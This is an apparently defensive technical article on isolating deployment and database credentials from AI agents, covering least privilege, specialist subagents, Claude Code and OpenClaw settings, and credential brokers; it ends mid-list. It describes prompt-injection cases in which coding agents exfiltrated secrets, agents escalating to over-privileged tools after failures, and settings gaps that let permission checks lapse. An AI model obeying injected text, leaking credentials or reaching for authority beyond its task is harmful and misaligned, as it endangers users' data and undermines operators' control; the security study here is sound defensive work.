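# Agent credentials and tool isolation: giving deployment and migration tools to specialist agents

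## Agents, tools and credentials: what is being separated

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with instructions and a set of tools, choosing each action based on what it has read so far. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes a user stating a task in ordinary language and a model working through it by repeatedly calling tools. A tool is a function outside the model, such as a web search, a file editor or a command that releases software. Some systems have a single agent. Others divide the work among several, so someone has to decide which agent gets which tool. This choice matters most when a tool can do lasting damage to a live service. Software teams routinely use two such tools, one that deploys new code and one that changes the production database, which holds customers' real orders.

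### How a tool call works

A language model produces only text. To use a tool, it writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments. The program around the model reads the request, runs the function and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. "The model never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*. OpenAI documents the same exchange for its own models. Some tools, such as web search, can run on the AI company's servers, but in Anthropic's scheme, tools that a developer defines run in the developer's application. A command that touches a company's own database normally uses a developer-defined tool, so the company's own code can reject the request before it takes effect.

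The database itself accepts a request only if it comes with a valid credential, such as a password, a secret key or a signed token. It doesn't check the reasoning behind the request, so it treats a mistaken command from an agent and a careful one from an engineer the same way if both carry the same password. Security engineers separate authentication, which establishes who is calling, from authorization, which determines whether the caller may take a particular action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) points out that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the delegated authority for a specific request.

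An agent can also have a tool without having the credential that the tool uses. If the production password is in a settings file on the machine where the agent runs its commands, the agent can read the password, use it in any command, and copy it into a message to the outside world. If the tool's code instead loads the password from somewhere the agent cannot reach, the agent can use the password only for what that tool does. Much of the disagreement over agent design concerns this difference between being able to use a secret and being able to see it.

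### Migrations, deployments and the running example

A deploy token is a credential that lets anyone who holds it release code to a running environment, replacing the program that customers are using. A migration runner is a program that applies changes to the structure or contents of a database. Developers write each change as a short script, called a migration, and the runner applies the scripts in order and records which ones it has applied.

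Errors in source code are easy to undo because version control keeps every earlier state. A database has no such history unless someone has set one up. When a migration drops a column, it deletes that column's values in every row. A reverse script can recreate the column, but only a backup can restore the values, and restoring yesterday's backup means losing today's orders or merging them in by hand. Deleting a volume (the unit of cloud storage that holds the database files) removes every table at once, along with any backups kept on the same volume. A bad release is easier to reverse because the operator can redeploy the previous version, but redeploying does not undo the wrong charges and confirmation emails that went out in the meantime. The previous version may also no longer run if a migration has since removed a column that it reads.

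The running example is an online shop that sells through several national storefronts. Its orders table records which storefront took each order, and the shop's code works out the currency from that. An engineer asks the main agent to store the currency directly. The main agent takes the user's request, plans the work and calls other agents. In this case, it changes the code and writes a migration that adds a currency column to the orders table, fills it in for all existing orders (a backfill), and drops the old storefront column. The migration must then run in production, and the new code must go live.

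| Step | Tool | Credential |
|---|---|---|
| Change the code, write the migration | File reader and editor | None beyond access to a working copy |
| Test against a scratch database | Command line | Password for the scratch database |
| Submit the change for review | Version-control client | Repository token that can write to a branch |
| Back up the production database | Cloud provider's snapshot command | Cloud key that can create snapshots |
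| Run the migration in production | Migration runner | Production database login that can alter tables |
| Release the new code | Deployment command | Deploy token for production |
| Check that orders still arrive | Log reader | Read-only monitoring key |

The agent spends most of its time on the tasks in the first two rows, where a mistake takes minutes to fix. The backup, migration and release are short but need the strong credentials. Those credentials also tend to allow more than the job requires. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a login must own a table to alter it, and an owner can also delete the table. A cloud key that can create snapshots may also be able to delete volumes, unless someone has restricted it.

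Dropping the storefront column in this migration creates two risks that engineers know well. If the backfill writes euros for the Swiss storefront, one query can repair the data while the column still exists, but the drop removes the information needed for the repair. Between the migration and the deployment, the old code also runs against a table missing a column it reads. A cautious team would therefore postpone the drop to a later migration. The agent in the example has not done so, yet every command it proposes is valid.

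### Who has authority when there are several agents

The shop could leave all seven rows to the main agent, or it could hand the production steps to a specialist agent. A specialist agent, which some products call a "subagent", has a narrow job and its own instructions and tools, and it works only when another agent calls on it. A system's agent graph consists of its agents and the links along which one agent can call another or hand it work.

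OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* describes two ways to connect agents. In a handoff, the specialist takes over the conversation with the user for that branch of the work. With agents as tools, the main agent calls the specialist as it would any other function and remains responsible for the answer. For the shop, this choice determines what a deployment specialist reads. After a handoff, it would typically see the engineer's own words. When called as a tool, it would typically see only the request the main agent wrote, including any errors in it. The guide advises starting with one agent and lists a few reasons for adding more. One is "policy isolation", which means putting an action in a separate agent so that the action has its own rules on who may trigger it, with what approval and with which credential.

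More agents mean more parties to any one action. Surapani and colleagues observe that the party choosing an action, the user who asked for the work, the runtime holding the credential and the service receiving the request may all be different. They arrange these parties in five layers, which fit the shop as follows:

- Layer 0 is the human user, here the engineer, whose request is the source of legitimate authority for everything below.
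- Layer 1 is the operator, the shop as a company, which picks the models and tools, issues the credentials and may forbid things that the engineer asks for.
- Layer 2 is the main agent. Its proposals need checking like anyone else's, since its position in the middle does not make it trustworthy.
- Layer 3 holds the specialist agents. Each can have separate instructions, memory and credentials, and each is a further place where authority can drift from what the engineer delegated.
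- Layer 4 holds the tool endpoints: the production database, the hosting provider, the code repository.

Each link in this order should pass on the same authority it received or less, a property called attenuation. Information follows other paths. The production database is at the bottom of the hierarchy because it receives commands, but it also returns text that the agents read, including anything a customer typed into the delivery-notes field of an order. Surapani and colleagues therefore keep two separate graphs, one for who delegated what to whom and one for where each piece of text came from, and argue that a system should consult both at each tool call. Their scheme, based on a review of 89 sources, provides a vocabulary, but experiments have to show which designs have the properties it names.

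### Two dangers

An agent can do harm even when no attacker has tampered with its inputs. It may connect to the production database thinking it is the scratch database, backfill the Swiss storefront's data incorrectly, or delete and recreate a table to clear an error message. It may also overreach. Christodorescu and colleagues warn that agents may try to evade a security policy because they are prone to reward hacking, which means satisfying the measure of success in a way the designers did not intend. For example, an agent might find a stray password and use it to finish a blocked migration.

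The other danger is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in the material it reads as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening model to approve the candidate. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can prevent this by submitting the text in a way that the database never treats as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next piece of text from all the text so far, instructions and data together. David C thinks that a complete fix may never arrive.

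Credentials are an obvious target for such an attack. In one of the eleven case studies that Christodorescu and colleagues collected, the coding agent Devin followed instructions planted on a web page and sent secrets from its environment to an attacker's server. In another, a prompt hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to read keys from a settings file and send them out inside the address lookup of a network command. Many other commands that could send data out required human approval, but by mistake that one did not. A third attack used a ticket in an issue tracker to extract secrets, potentially including cloud credentials, through the code editor Cursor, and worked only where the developer had turned off confirmation prompts. The cases show that these attacks can work on products people use, but not how often they succeed in ordinary work.

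A safeguard can work well against one danger and badly against the other. Hiding the production password from the agent prevents its theft, but the agent can still request the wrong migration through the proper tool. Similarly, a check that catches 99% of bad commands would prevent nearly all the accidents it covers, but an attacker can deliberately look for the remaining 1% and exploit it. Christodorescu and colleagues raise this objection to protection that relies on a model's judgment.

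### Least privilege and the confused deputy

The principle of least privilege dates from 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder listed it sixth among eight design principles for multi-user systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Under this principle, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their first reason for it was to limit the damage from accidents and errors, rather than from attacks. It also reduces interactions among privileged programs and leaves investigators with fewer programs to audit when someone misuses a privilege.

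Saltzer and Schroeder's paper opens with the example of an airline where reservation agents can make and cancel bookings, while boarding agents can also print the passenger list. The airline might withhold printing from the reservation desk so that the right level of management reviews any police request for a list. This is policy isolation applied to human agents, described half a century ago. A related principle, separation of privilege, requires two keys held by different parties, as with a safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception can open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder presented all eight of their design principles as warnings of possible trouble and said they were not absolute rules.

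The confused deputy is a program that uses its own permissions on behalf of a requester who lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) takes the idea from a "nearly true story" at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use. To let it save them, the operators gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. When one user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system saw that the compiler had permission to write there, and the compiler overwrote the bills.

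Hardy was interested in why no single line of code was to blame. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until the compiler received the licence. The compiler then had authority from two sources, its user and its home directory, and no way to specify which to use for a given file. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a token that both identifies an object and grants access to it. The user would pass the compiler a capability for the output file. A user with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

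A deployment specialist with a deploy token is in the compiler's position. It has its own authority and takes requests from a main agent that lacks that authority and may have read something hostile. The main agent's effective authority is everything it can bring about directly or by asking others, so it depends on whether such requests succeed. The problem is harder for agents than it was for Hardy's compiler, because the compiler received the file name as a separate item, while a model receives the request, its own rules and any quoted material as one stretch of text. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies for this reason, and advises designers to plan for a risk that they can reduce but not remove.

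Least privilege is also hard to apply to agents because it presupposes a known job. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does, requests permissions to match, and lets others inspect the code to see whether it needs them. An agent has no fixed job until someone gives it a task. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to post a comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a code-hosting service, saying that the work is done. The right permissions would cover only that page and its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the right permissions change, but by then the agent has read text written by strangers, so its own assessment of what permissions it needs is suspect.

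In practice, they write, an agent can typically use all its tools, whether or not the current task requires them. Current products let developers shorten the list for each agent, but developers have to do this themselves. In the shop, a main agent that holds every credential listed in the table could delete the orders table while correcting a spelling mistake in the page footer.

Removing unneeded tools does not help when an agent needs the access it has. Christodorescu and colleagues mention a coding agent that must have a key to upload a container image (a packaged program ready to run) to a deployment endpoint. If access can only be granted or denied, the operator has to grant it, but the operator wants the agent to use the key only for that upload. The known techniques for tracking where a secret flows fail inside a language model, because any output may depend on any input. The shop's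 deploy token raises the same problem.

Engineers and researchers have drawn three different conclusions. The first is to give the migration runner and the deployment tool to one specialist agent, with its own rules and approvals, and withhold them from the main agent. The second is to keep the credentials out of every agent. A credential broker holds the secrets and makes the authenticated calls itself, behind a policy gate, which is ordinary code that allows, refuses or refers each proposed action. The third is to grant authority only for the task at hand, so that permission to run a particular migration and release a particular version starts with the task and expires as soon as the action is complete. In *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025) ask that any extra right expire at that point.

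## The case for giving dangerous tools to a specialist agent

The specialist agent needs the least new infrastructure of the three designs, because agent products already let developers give each agent its own tools. But the companies that sell this feature recommend using it sparingly. OpenAI advises developers to start with one agent and add specialists only when they materially improve "capability isolation", "policy isolation", the clarity of the prompts or the legibility of the traces (the records of what each agent read, wrote and called).

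### When a separate agent is worth having

OpenAI does not define capability isolation or policy isolation. Capability isolation means that a tool appears in only one agent's tool list, so no other agent can call it directly. Policy isolation concerns the rules for using the tool. A team can have one without the other. If the online shop gives the migration runner to a specialist but lets the specialist use it without approval, the shop has isolated the capability but not the policy. The case for a specialist is strongest when the shop isolates both.

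OpenAI also warns that splitting too early adds prompts, traces and approval surfaces (points where someone must allow or refuse an action) without necessarily improving the work. If the shop gave each of its seven steps to a different agent, it would have seven sets of instructions to maintain. An engineer who wanted to know why the backfill wrote euros for the Swiss storefront might have to read several traces.

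The usual reasons for splitting an agent concern performance much more than danger. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends getting as much as possible out of a single agent first, and splitting when it fails to follow complicated instructions or keeps choosing the wrong tool. According to the guide, some systems manage more than 15 distinct tools, while others struggle with fewer than 10 overlapping ones. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* adds that too many specialists make automatic delegation less reliable, and that dependent steps usually run more cleanly in one session.

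OpenAI's test for using a separate agent is whether the next branch of the work truly needs different instructions, tools or policy. Editing the shop's code, testing it and submitting it for review don't, so they can stay with the main agent. The production steps need all three to be different. The backup, the migration and the release also depend on one another, which is a reason to give them to one specialist instead of three. The agent that drops the storefront column has to know which version of the code is running at that moment, and separate migration and deployment agents would each have half of that knowledge. The drawback is that one agent can then both alter the database and replace the program.

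### What the split changes

The main agent does most of the reading. To add the currency column, it may open an issue report, a payment company's documentation and a forum post about backfills. Strangers wrote all of these, and any of them could contain an injected instruction. If the main agent has the migration runner, it could carry out that instruction on the production database with a single tool call. Without the runner, the most it can do through its own tools is ask the specialist. A later section considers whether asking is enough to get the instruction carried out.

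A single agent often has far more access than its task requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service, with an older type of access token. The assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one repository takes two read-only tools. In an attack the paper cites, an instruction planted in a public repository steered an agent into reading its user's private repositories and publishing the contents. A token that could only read the public repository would have prevented this, but the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires write access. With two agents, the one that reads strangers' text can hold the read-only token while the other holds a token that can write.

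The specialist needs to read only the migration file, a version number and the results of its own commands, so fewer outsiders can put text in front of it. Its instructions can also go into detail that would clutter a general prompt. Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, part of the documentation for its agent development kit, gives the example of a database-migration subagent with knowledge of rollback strategies and data integrity checks. The shop's version could include a rule never to drop a column that the running code still reads. Command results can still contain text from outsiders, though. A query on the orders table returns whatever customers typed as delivery notes, so the shop should build production tools that return row counts and error codes instead of whole rows.

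Approval rules also become easier to write. OpenAI's practical guide suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk according to whether it can write, whether its effects are reversible, which account permissions it needs and how much money is at stake. The rating can trigger a pause before the tool runs. If all the high-risk tools belong to one agent, a team can pause every call that agent makes, and an auditor has one set of rules to check.

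Giving dangerous tools to a specialist may also help people review permission prompts more carefully. Parkinson and colleagues cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. A person who has just approved forty file edits may well approve a request to drop a database column too. A specialist that acts a few times per release would produce only a few prompts, each about something that matters. This argument is plausible, but the 93% figure doesn't prove it, since users would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless.

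### How often agents choose a stronger tool than they need

Agents also pick the wrong tool when nobody is attacking them. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated scenarios in eight fields, including databases and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario has a task and six tools. Three are ordinary, and three have more authority than the task needs, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip validation. Any of the six can complete the task alone, so an agent never has a good reason to use a stronger one. Two language models checked that each tool was sufficient, and human reviewers removed the doubtful cases. The first call to each ordinary tool returns a temporary fault, such as a connection error, but calling it again succeeds.

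A choice counts as over-privileged if the agent calls a stronger tool while at least one ordinary tool is still untried. Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did it in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Some of the highest rates were on infrastructure tasks. DeepSeek-v3.2 made an over-privileged choice in 46.4% of infrastructure tasks and 26.5% of database tasks.

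Most of these choices followed a failure. GPT-5.2 started with a stronger tool in only 5 scenarios. It switched to one after trying a single ordinary tool in 13 scenarios, and after trying two in 35. The shop can expect the same pattern when connections to the scratch database fail twice and the main agent's tool list includes a production runner that would work.

General safety training did not help much. After AgentAlign, a method that teaches models to refuse harmful tasks, the over-privileged rate of Ministral-8B fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and that of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Yang and colleagues did better by training models on the problem itself, which lowered Qwen3-8B's rate, though only to 27% of scenarios.

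To test whether the agents just didn't know which tools were powerful, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, reran all 544 scenarios on eight models. They tried telling agents to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry at the same level after a failure. They also tried labelling each tool with its privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10, and then combined the two. Besides the original measure, they counted every scenario in which the agent used a stronger tool at any point. The original measure leaves out an agent that tries all three ordinary tools once and then escalates, even though a simple retry would have worked.

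| Model | Stronger tool before trying all ordinary ones: no help | Same, with instruction and labels | Stronger tool at any point: no help | Same, with instruction and labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 2.9% | 77.2% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 0.9% | 62.9% | 51.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 1.7% | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 0.0% | 16.0% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 0.9% | 7.9% | 3.3% |

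Even with both the instruction and the labels, Kimi K2.5 used an unnecessary stronger tool in more than half of the scenarios in the second pair of columns, though the problem looks nearly solved in the first pair. Labels alone mostly delayed the move to a stronger tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had low rates partly because it tended to try each ordinary tool once, then stop and report the failure, so it completed only 19.9% of tasks without help. Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels are an easy addition to enforcement but cannot replace it.

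Removing the stronger tools from the agent's list is about the simplest enforcement available. Llama-3.1-8B illustrated the effect by accident in the rerun. After its first error, it often called a tool that did not exist (in 96 of the 544 scenarios without help), and each such call ended the run without changing anything. Likewise, an agent that tries to call a missing production runner loses time but does no damage.

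The evidence is limited because the tools were simulated and the faults were scripted. The rates also depend on the set-up: Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.9% in the original study and 12.9% in the rerun. Newer models may behave better, and Anthropic's settings already offer Claude Opus 5.5. Most importantly, neither study gave an agent a specialist to call, so they don't measure how much a specialist would reduce the harm. Together they show that agents often reach for authority they don't need and that advice only partly restrains them, which supports withholding the tool. A specialist could do the same with its own tools, so the shop should give it a runner that applies one reviewed migration, without a general database console alongside it.

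### Two ways of calling the specialist

In OpenAI's development kit, a handoff is a function that the first agent calls. The runtime then immediately starts the new agent and passes it the latest conversation state. The transfer is one-way unless the developer adds a second handoff back. Calling an agent as a tool also links two agents in the agent graph, but it passes different information between them.

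| | Handoff | Agent as tool |
|---|---|---|
| Passes to the specialist | Control and the latest conversation state | A request from the main agent |
| Returns to the main agent | Nothing, unless the developer adds a handoff back | The specialist's result |
| Answers the user | The specialist | The main agent |

A handoff suits a customer who needs the refunds department. It is riskier for the shop's production steps, because the conversation state passed to the specialist can include the issue report and forum post that the main agent read. The specialist then receives the engineer's own words, but it may also receive the injected instruction that the split was meant to keep out. A shop that chose handoffs would need to filter the history before passing it on, which OpenAI's kit allows.

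Claude Code uses the agent-as-tool pattern by default. An ordinary subagent starts with a fresh context and receives one string of text from the main agent, without the earlier conversation or the main agent's tool results. Only its final message comes back. The engineer can name the specialist, but the main agent still writes the request to it. Subagents also lack the tool for asking the user questions. If a production specialist noticed that the old code was still reading the storefront column, it could therefore only stop and report to the main agent, which may shorten the warning before the engineer sees it. Anthropic suggests instructing the main agent to repeat a subagent's report word for word when the wording matters.

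Text from the production database can also reach the main agent through the report. Claude Code adds a header stating that any approvals claimed in the report carry no authority from the user. It also scans the report for text that imitates its own system messages and marks any it finds. The scan does not determine whether the content is malicious. If the report leads the main agent to make a tool call, that call still goes through the session's permission checks.

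### The shop's configuration in Claude Code

A developer defines a subagent in a text file, with settings at the top and the agent's instructions below. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents the settings fields, two of which control tools. The `tools` field is an allowlist, which gives the agent only the tools it names. The `disallowedTools` field is a denylist, which removes the tools it names and leaves the rest. If a file contains both, Claude Code applies the denylist first. An allowlist is safer for production work because the agent can't use tools added to the session later unless someone lists them.

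Tools can also come from outside Claude Code, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard by which a separate program, called an MCP server, offers tools to an agent. This is how the shop can give the specialist a tool that the main agent lacks. The two files below are an illustration built from Anthropic's documented fields. The first is for the main agent:

```yaml
---
name: shop-main
description: Plans changes, edits code, tests on the scratch database
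tools: Agent(production-release), Read, Grep, Glob, Edit, Write, Bash, WebFetch
---
Plan and write the change. Never describe a release as done
until production-release has reported it.
```

The second is for the specialist:

```yaml
---
name: production-release
description: Backs up production, applies one reviewed migration, releases the matching version
tools: Read, mcp__production__*
omitClaudeMd: true
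mcpServers:
  - production:
      type: stdio
      command: shop-production-tools
---
Take a backup first. Stop and report if the running version
still reads a column that the migration drops.
```

The engineer starts the session with `claude --agent shop-main`. The main agent can read the web, edit files and run shell commands, and `production-release` is the only specialist it may call. The specialist can read files and use the tools of the `production` server, whose program holds the database login and the deploy token. Because the specialist's file defines that server inline, Claude Code connects it when the specialist starts and disconnects it when the specialist finishes. The main agent never has those tools in its list. The runtime beneath both agents determines whether the main agent's shell could start the same program or read the same secrets from disk.

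Claude Code loads the project's instruction files for custom subagents by default, and the `omitClaudeMd` line prevents this for the specialist. The specialist still receives a snapshot of the repository's status and recent commits, unless the shop turns the snapshot off for the session.

### Where the settings mislead

The most basic mistake is leaving out the `tools` line. The subagent then inherits every tool available to subagents, including the main conversation's MCP tools. A release specialist could then fetch web pages, even though its reading was meant to be kept narrow. Misspelling `tools:` as `tool:` has the same effect, because Claude Code ignores the unrecognised field and still runs the subagent, with no error in the session. Recent versions record the unknown field in a debug log.

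None of these restrictions apply to a forked subagent, or fork, which is a copy of the agent that starts it, with exactly the same tools and the whole conversation so far. If the main agent has production tools, every fork of it has them too. A fork also lacks the benefit of a fresh context, because it inherits everything the parent has read. Fork mode, which lets Claude start forks on its own, is on by default in current versions. The shop can stop Claude from starting forks by adding `Agent(fork)` to the deny rules in its settings.

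Shell commands are harder to restrict to one agent. Suppose the shop releases code by typing `deploy production` in a shell, and wants the specialist but not the main agent to be able to do this. Adding `Bash(deploy *)` to the main agent's `disallowedTools` removes the whole shell tool. A deny rule in the session's settings can block one command and keep the shell, but it also applies to subagents, so the specialist couldn't deploy either. Because neither setting can withhold a shell command from the main agent and leave it to the specialist, the production tool has to come from a server that only the specialist's file defines.

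Claude Code does offer finer control through hooks, which are scripts that can run before a tool call and block it. A hook in an agent's file runs only while that agent is active. Anthropic's example rejects shell commands containing words such as `DELETE` or `DROP`. The documentation prints two versions of the script, and only the second catches `REPLACE` and `MERGE`. Neither would catch a command that runs a file of SQL statements, because the dangerous words are in the file. Blocking a list of words is therefore a weaker safeguard than withholding the tool.

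Inline servers and hooks also fail differently. Claude Code loads them from a project folder's agent files only after the user trusts the folder. In an untrusted folder, it skips the server, so the specialist has no production tools. It also skips the hook, so the subagent runs without the check. On macOS or Linux, a hook script without the executable flag also fails without blocking anything.

The shop can't rely on `Agent(production-release)` to limit who may call the specialist, because that form works only for an agent running as the main thread. In a subagent's file, Claude Code ignores the names in the brackets, so any subagent with the `Agent` tool may call any other that the session's rules don't forbid. By default, subagents can nest three layers below the main conversation. If the shop later adds a research specialist that reads web pages and has `Agent` in its list, that specialist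 can call `production-release` directly. The shop can prevent this by leaving `Agent` out of every specialist's list or setting the nesting limit to one layer.

The location of the specialist's definition file also matters, because the main agent can edit files. Claude Code picks up an edited subagent file within seconds and uses the new definition for the next delegation. An organisation can instead deliver the definition through managed settings, which administrators control and which take precedence over a project file with the same name. Distributing it as a plugin would not work, because Claude Code ignores the server, hook and permission-mode fields in plugin subagents.

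### What happens to approvals

Policy isolation requires the specialist to have its own approval rules, and Claude Code only partly supports this. Each session runs in a permission mode that determines when the user has to approve an action. A subagent's file can set its own `permissionMode`, but whether that setting takes effect depends on the main conversation's mode.

| Main conversation's mode | Mode of the specialist |
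|---|---|
| `default` (asks for permission) or `dontAsk` (refuses whatever would need asking) | The specialist's own setting, though it cannot turn on `bypassPermissions` |
| `acceptEdits` (accepts file edits in the working folder) | `acceptEdits` |
| `auto` (a classifier reviews actions) | `auto`, with the main conversation's rules |
| `bypassPermissions` (skips prompts) | `bypassPermissions` |
| `plan` (read-only exploration) | `plan` |

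A specialist with no setting of its own inherits the main conversation's mode. The fourth row is the most worrying case. An engineer who is tired of approving file edits might start the session in `bypassPermissions`, which would also remove the prompt before the production migration, even if the specialist's file specifies `default`. Claude Code keeps a short list of actions that no mode approves automatically, but a team can't assume that its own migration tool is on the list. It has to either keep release sessions out of that mode or configure the production server to require approval.

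Answering a single permission prompt can also affect more than the call that triggered it. Subagents run in the background by default, and when a background subagent needs permission, the prompt appears in the main session with the subagent's name. If the engineer chooses an answer that lasts for the session, Claude Code applies it to the whole session, including the main agent. For a shell command, this would give the main agent the permission that the shop wanted to withhold. The main agent can't use a tool on the specialist's own server because it doesn't have that tool, but the specialist's next migration may run without a prompt. The engineer should therefore approve production calls one at a time.

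Regardless of these settings, a message from another agent can't count as the user's approval of a pending prompt or change a subagent's permission settings. The main agent can redirect the specialist partway through a job or resume it after it has finished, but it can't answer the prompt for the user.

### OpenClaw's rules compared

OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that also runs subagents, combines the same ideas in a different order. It first works out which tools the parent or target agent may use, then applies further restrictions to subagents. Its *Sub-agent tool policy* lists tools that subagents always lose, including those for scheduling jobs and sending messages directly, and an ordinary allow entry can't restore them. If an allow entry and a deny entry conflict, the deny entry applies.

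The main difference for the shop is that the allow list for subagents is a final filter, which can only narrow what the earlier stages produced. Adding the migration runner to that list doesn't grant it to the specialist. The operator has to grant it earlier, in a field called `alsoAllow`. OpenClaw offers this field both in the general tool settings and for individual agents. The shop needs the individual one, because putting the runner in the general settings would also make it available to the main agent unless another rule removed it.

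| | Claude Code | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for a subagent's tools | The main conversation's tools, minus a short list | The policy of the parent or target agent, minus a fixed list |
| Giving one specialist an extra tool | An MCP server defined in its own file | An `alsoAllow` entry for that agent |
| Effect of an allow list | Keeps only the named tools | Keeps only the named tools, and cannot restore removed ones |
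| Default nesting | Up to three layers of subagents | Subagents at a depth of less than 5 can start others |

In both products, the specialist gets its extra tool from the operator's configuration, not from the main agent. This breaks the rule of attenuation, because the main agent sends a request and the specialist adds the authority to carry it out. This is intentional, but it also creates the confused-deputy problem.

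## The case for keeping credentials out of every agent

The specialist agent in the shop's configuration is still a language model that decides whether to alter the production database based on what it reads. Because it reads a narrow range of text, a successful injection is less likely, but nobody can predict how a model will respond to every text it might receive. Engineers who want credentials out of every agent would therefore keep the database login and the deploy token in ordinary code, which applies the same check every time.

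Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an exercise that supports keeping credentials out of agents. In February 2026, a researcher testing the company's defences persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine set-up work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials, encode them and send them to an outside server. The agent did this in 24 of 25 runs. Because the user had entered the instructions, a classifier looking for departures from the user's intent had none to detect. A specialist with a fresh context would probably have done the same, since the step looked like part of its job. Anthropic concludes that only the environment could have stopped the attack, by blocking the outgoing message or keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

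Models resist injected text better when it comes from a web page or a file. Anthropic reports that on one benchmark, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, succeed about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt and 5–6% of the time when the attacker has 100 attempts and adapts them to the model's responses. An attacker who can post comments on a public issue tracker may well get 100 attempts.

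The shop could instead give the specialist a weaker token. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, which describes the company's hosted agent service, considers this option but doesn't rely on it. Limiting a token assumes that the model can't do much harm with the access it still has, and that assumption may fail as models improve. Anthropic therefore moved the tokens out of reach of the sandbox, the closed environment where the model's code runs.

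### A broker that makes the call

*Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, describes one of the simplest credential brokers. It places a proxy in a second container beside each agent's container and keeps all the keys there. The agent sends its request to the proxy, which adds the right key, forwards the request and returns the response. The proxy also limits how often the agent can call, which destinations it can reach and how much it can send. An attacker who takes over the agent can use the proxy but can't copy the keys.

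Other brokers differ in how the agent refers to a secret. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), the agent writes a named placeholder, and a gateway replaces it with the secret only after authorising the call. In Anthropic's hosted service, a proxy receives a token associated with the agent's session, fetches the matching credential from a vault and calls the outside service. Neither the model nor the program that runs its loop receives the credential.

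A proxy that forwards any request would still leave the agent with a lot of power, because it could change the destination or the contents. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, therefore built a broker that constructs only requests of an approved shape. Like Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, it uses capabilities. A request goes through six stages:

1. The agent's runtime opens a session. The broker asks the operating system which process is calling, so a process can't simply claim an identity.
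2. The agent asks for a capability, stating the purpose, the secret and the limits it will accept, such as one host and one path.
3. The broker compares this with its policy and grants it, refuses it or demands further approval.
4. The agent receives a handle and uses it with its arguments. The handle works only in that session, until it expires or reaches its limit on calls.
5. The broker checks the arguments, adds the secret and performs the action itself.
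6. The broker records the action in a log designed to reveal later tampering.

The fifth stage includes checking a web request's body against a declared structure. For SSH, the usual way to run commands on another machine, the broker accepts only commands that match an approved template and confirms that the remote machine has the expected key. The shop could approve a single template, `migrate apply`, with a migration number as its only argument.

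Jin and colleagues tested the broker, CapSeal, with prompts that asked the agent to reveal its key. Over HTTP, two comparison systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial, while CapSeal never did. None of the three leaked an SSH key, so those trials show no advantage for CapSeal. The researchers also tried to make the agent use a credential on the wrong host or for a forbidden command. No system carried out such a request, including the two without a broker, so the experiment doesn't show that CapSeal prevents misuse. CapSeal added little delay, about 0.15 milliseconds for an HTTP request.

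A broker also provides little protection if copies of the secrets remain elsewhere. *Caging the Agents* describes an audit that found credentials in shell start-up files, workspace settings, and configuration files that any user of the machine could read. *aiAuthZ* suggests scanning an agent's configuration for built-in tools that bypass the gateway, and placing the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Its strongest measure is to keep secrets only on the gateway, so that a tool that evades the checks has no credentials to use.

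### A pipeline that holds the deploy token

Many software teams already have something close to a broker in their build pipeline, the service that tests, packages and releases code when the repository changes. The pipeline holds the deploy token, and developers change production by getting their code merged into the main branch. An agent can contribute code the same way, without a production credential.

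On GitHub, a team defines its pipeline in workflow files inside the repository. The team can store the deploy token under an "environment", a named target such as `production`, and add rules that limit which branches may deploy there and require a named reviewer to approve the job. The job receives the environment's secrets only after it passes these rules. If the team stored the token as an ordinary repository secret instead, an agent with permission to push workflow files could add a job on its own branch that sends the token elsewhere.

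With such a pipeline, the currency change would go through these steps:

1. The agent edits the code, writes the migration, tests both on the scratch database and opens a change request, which GitHub calls a pull request.
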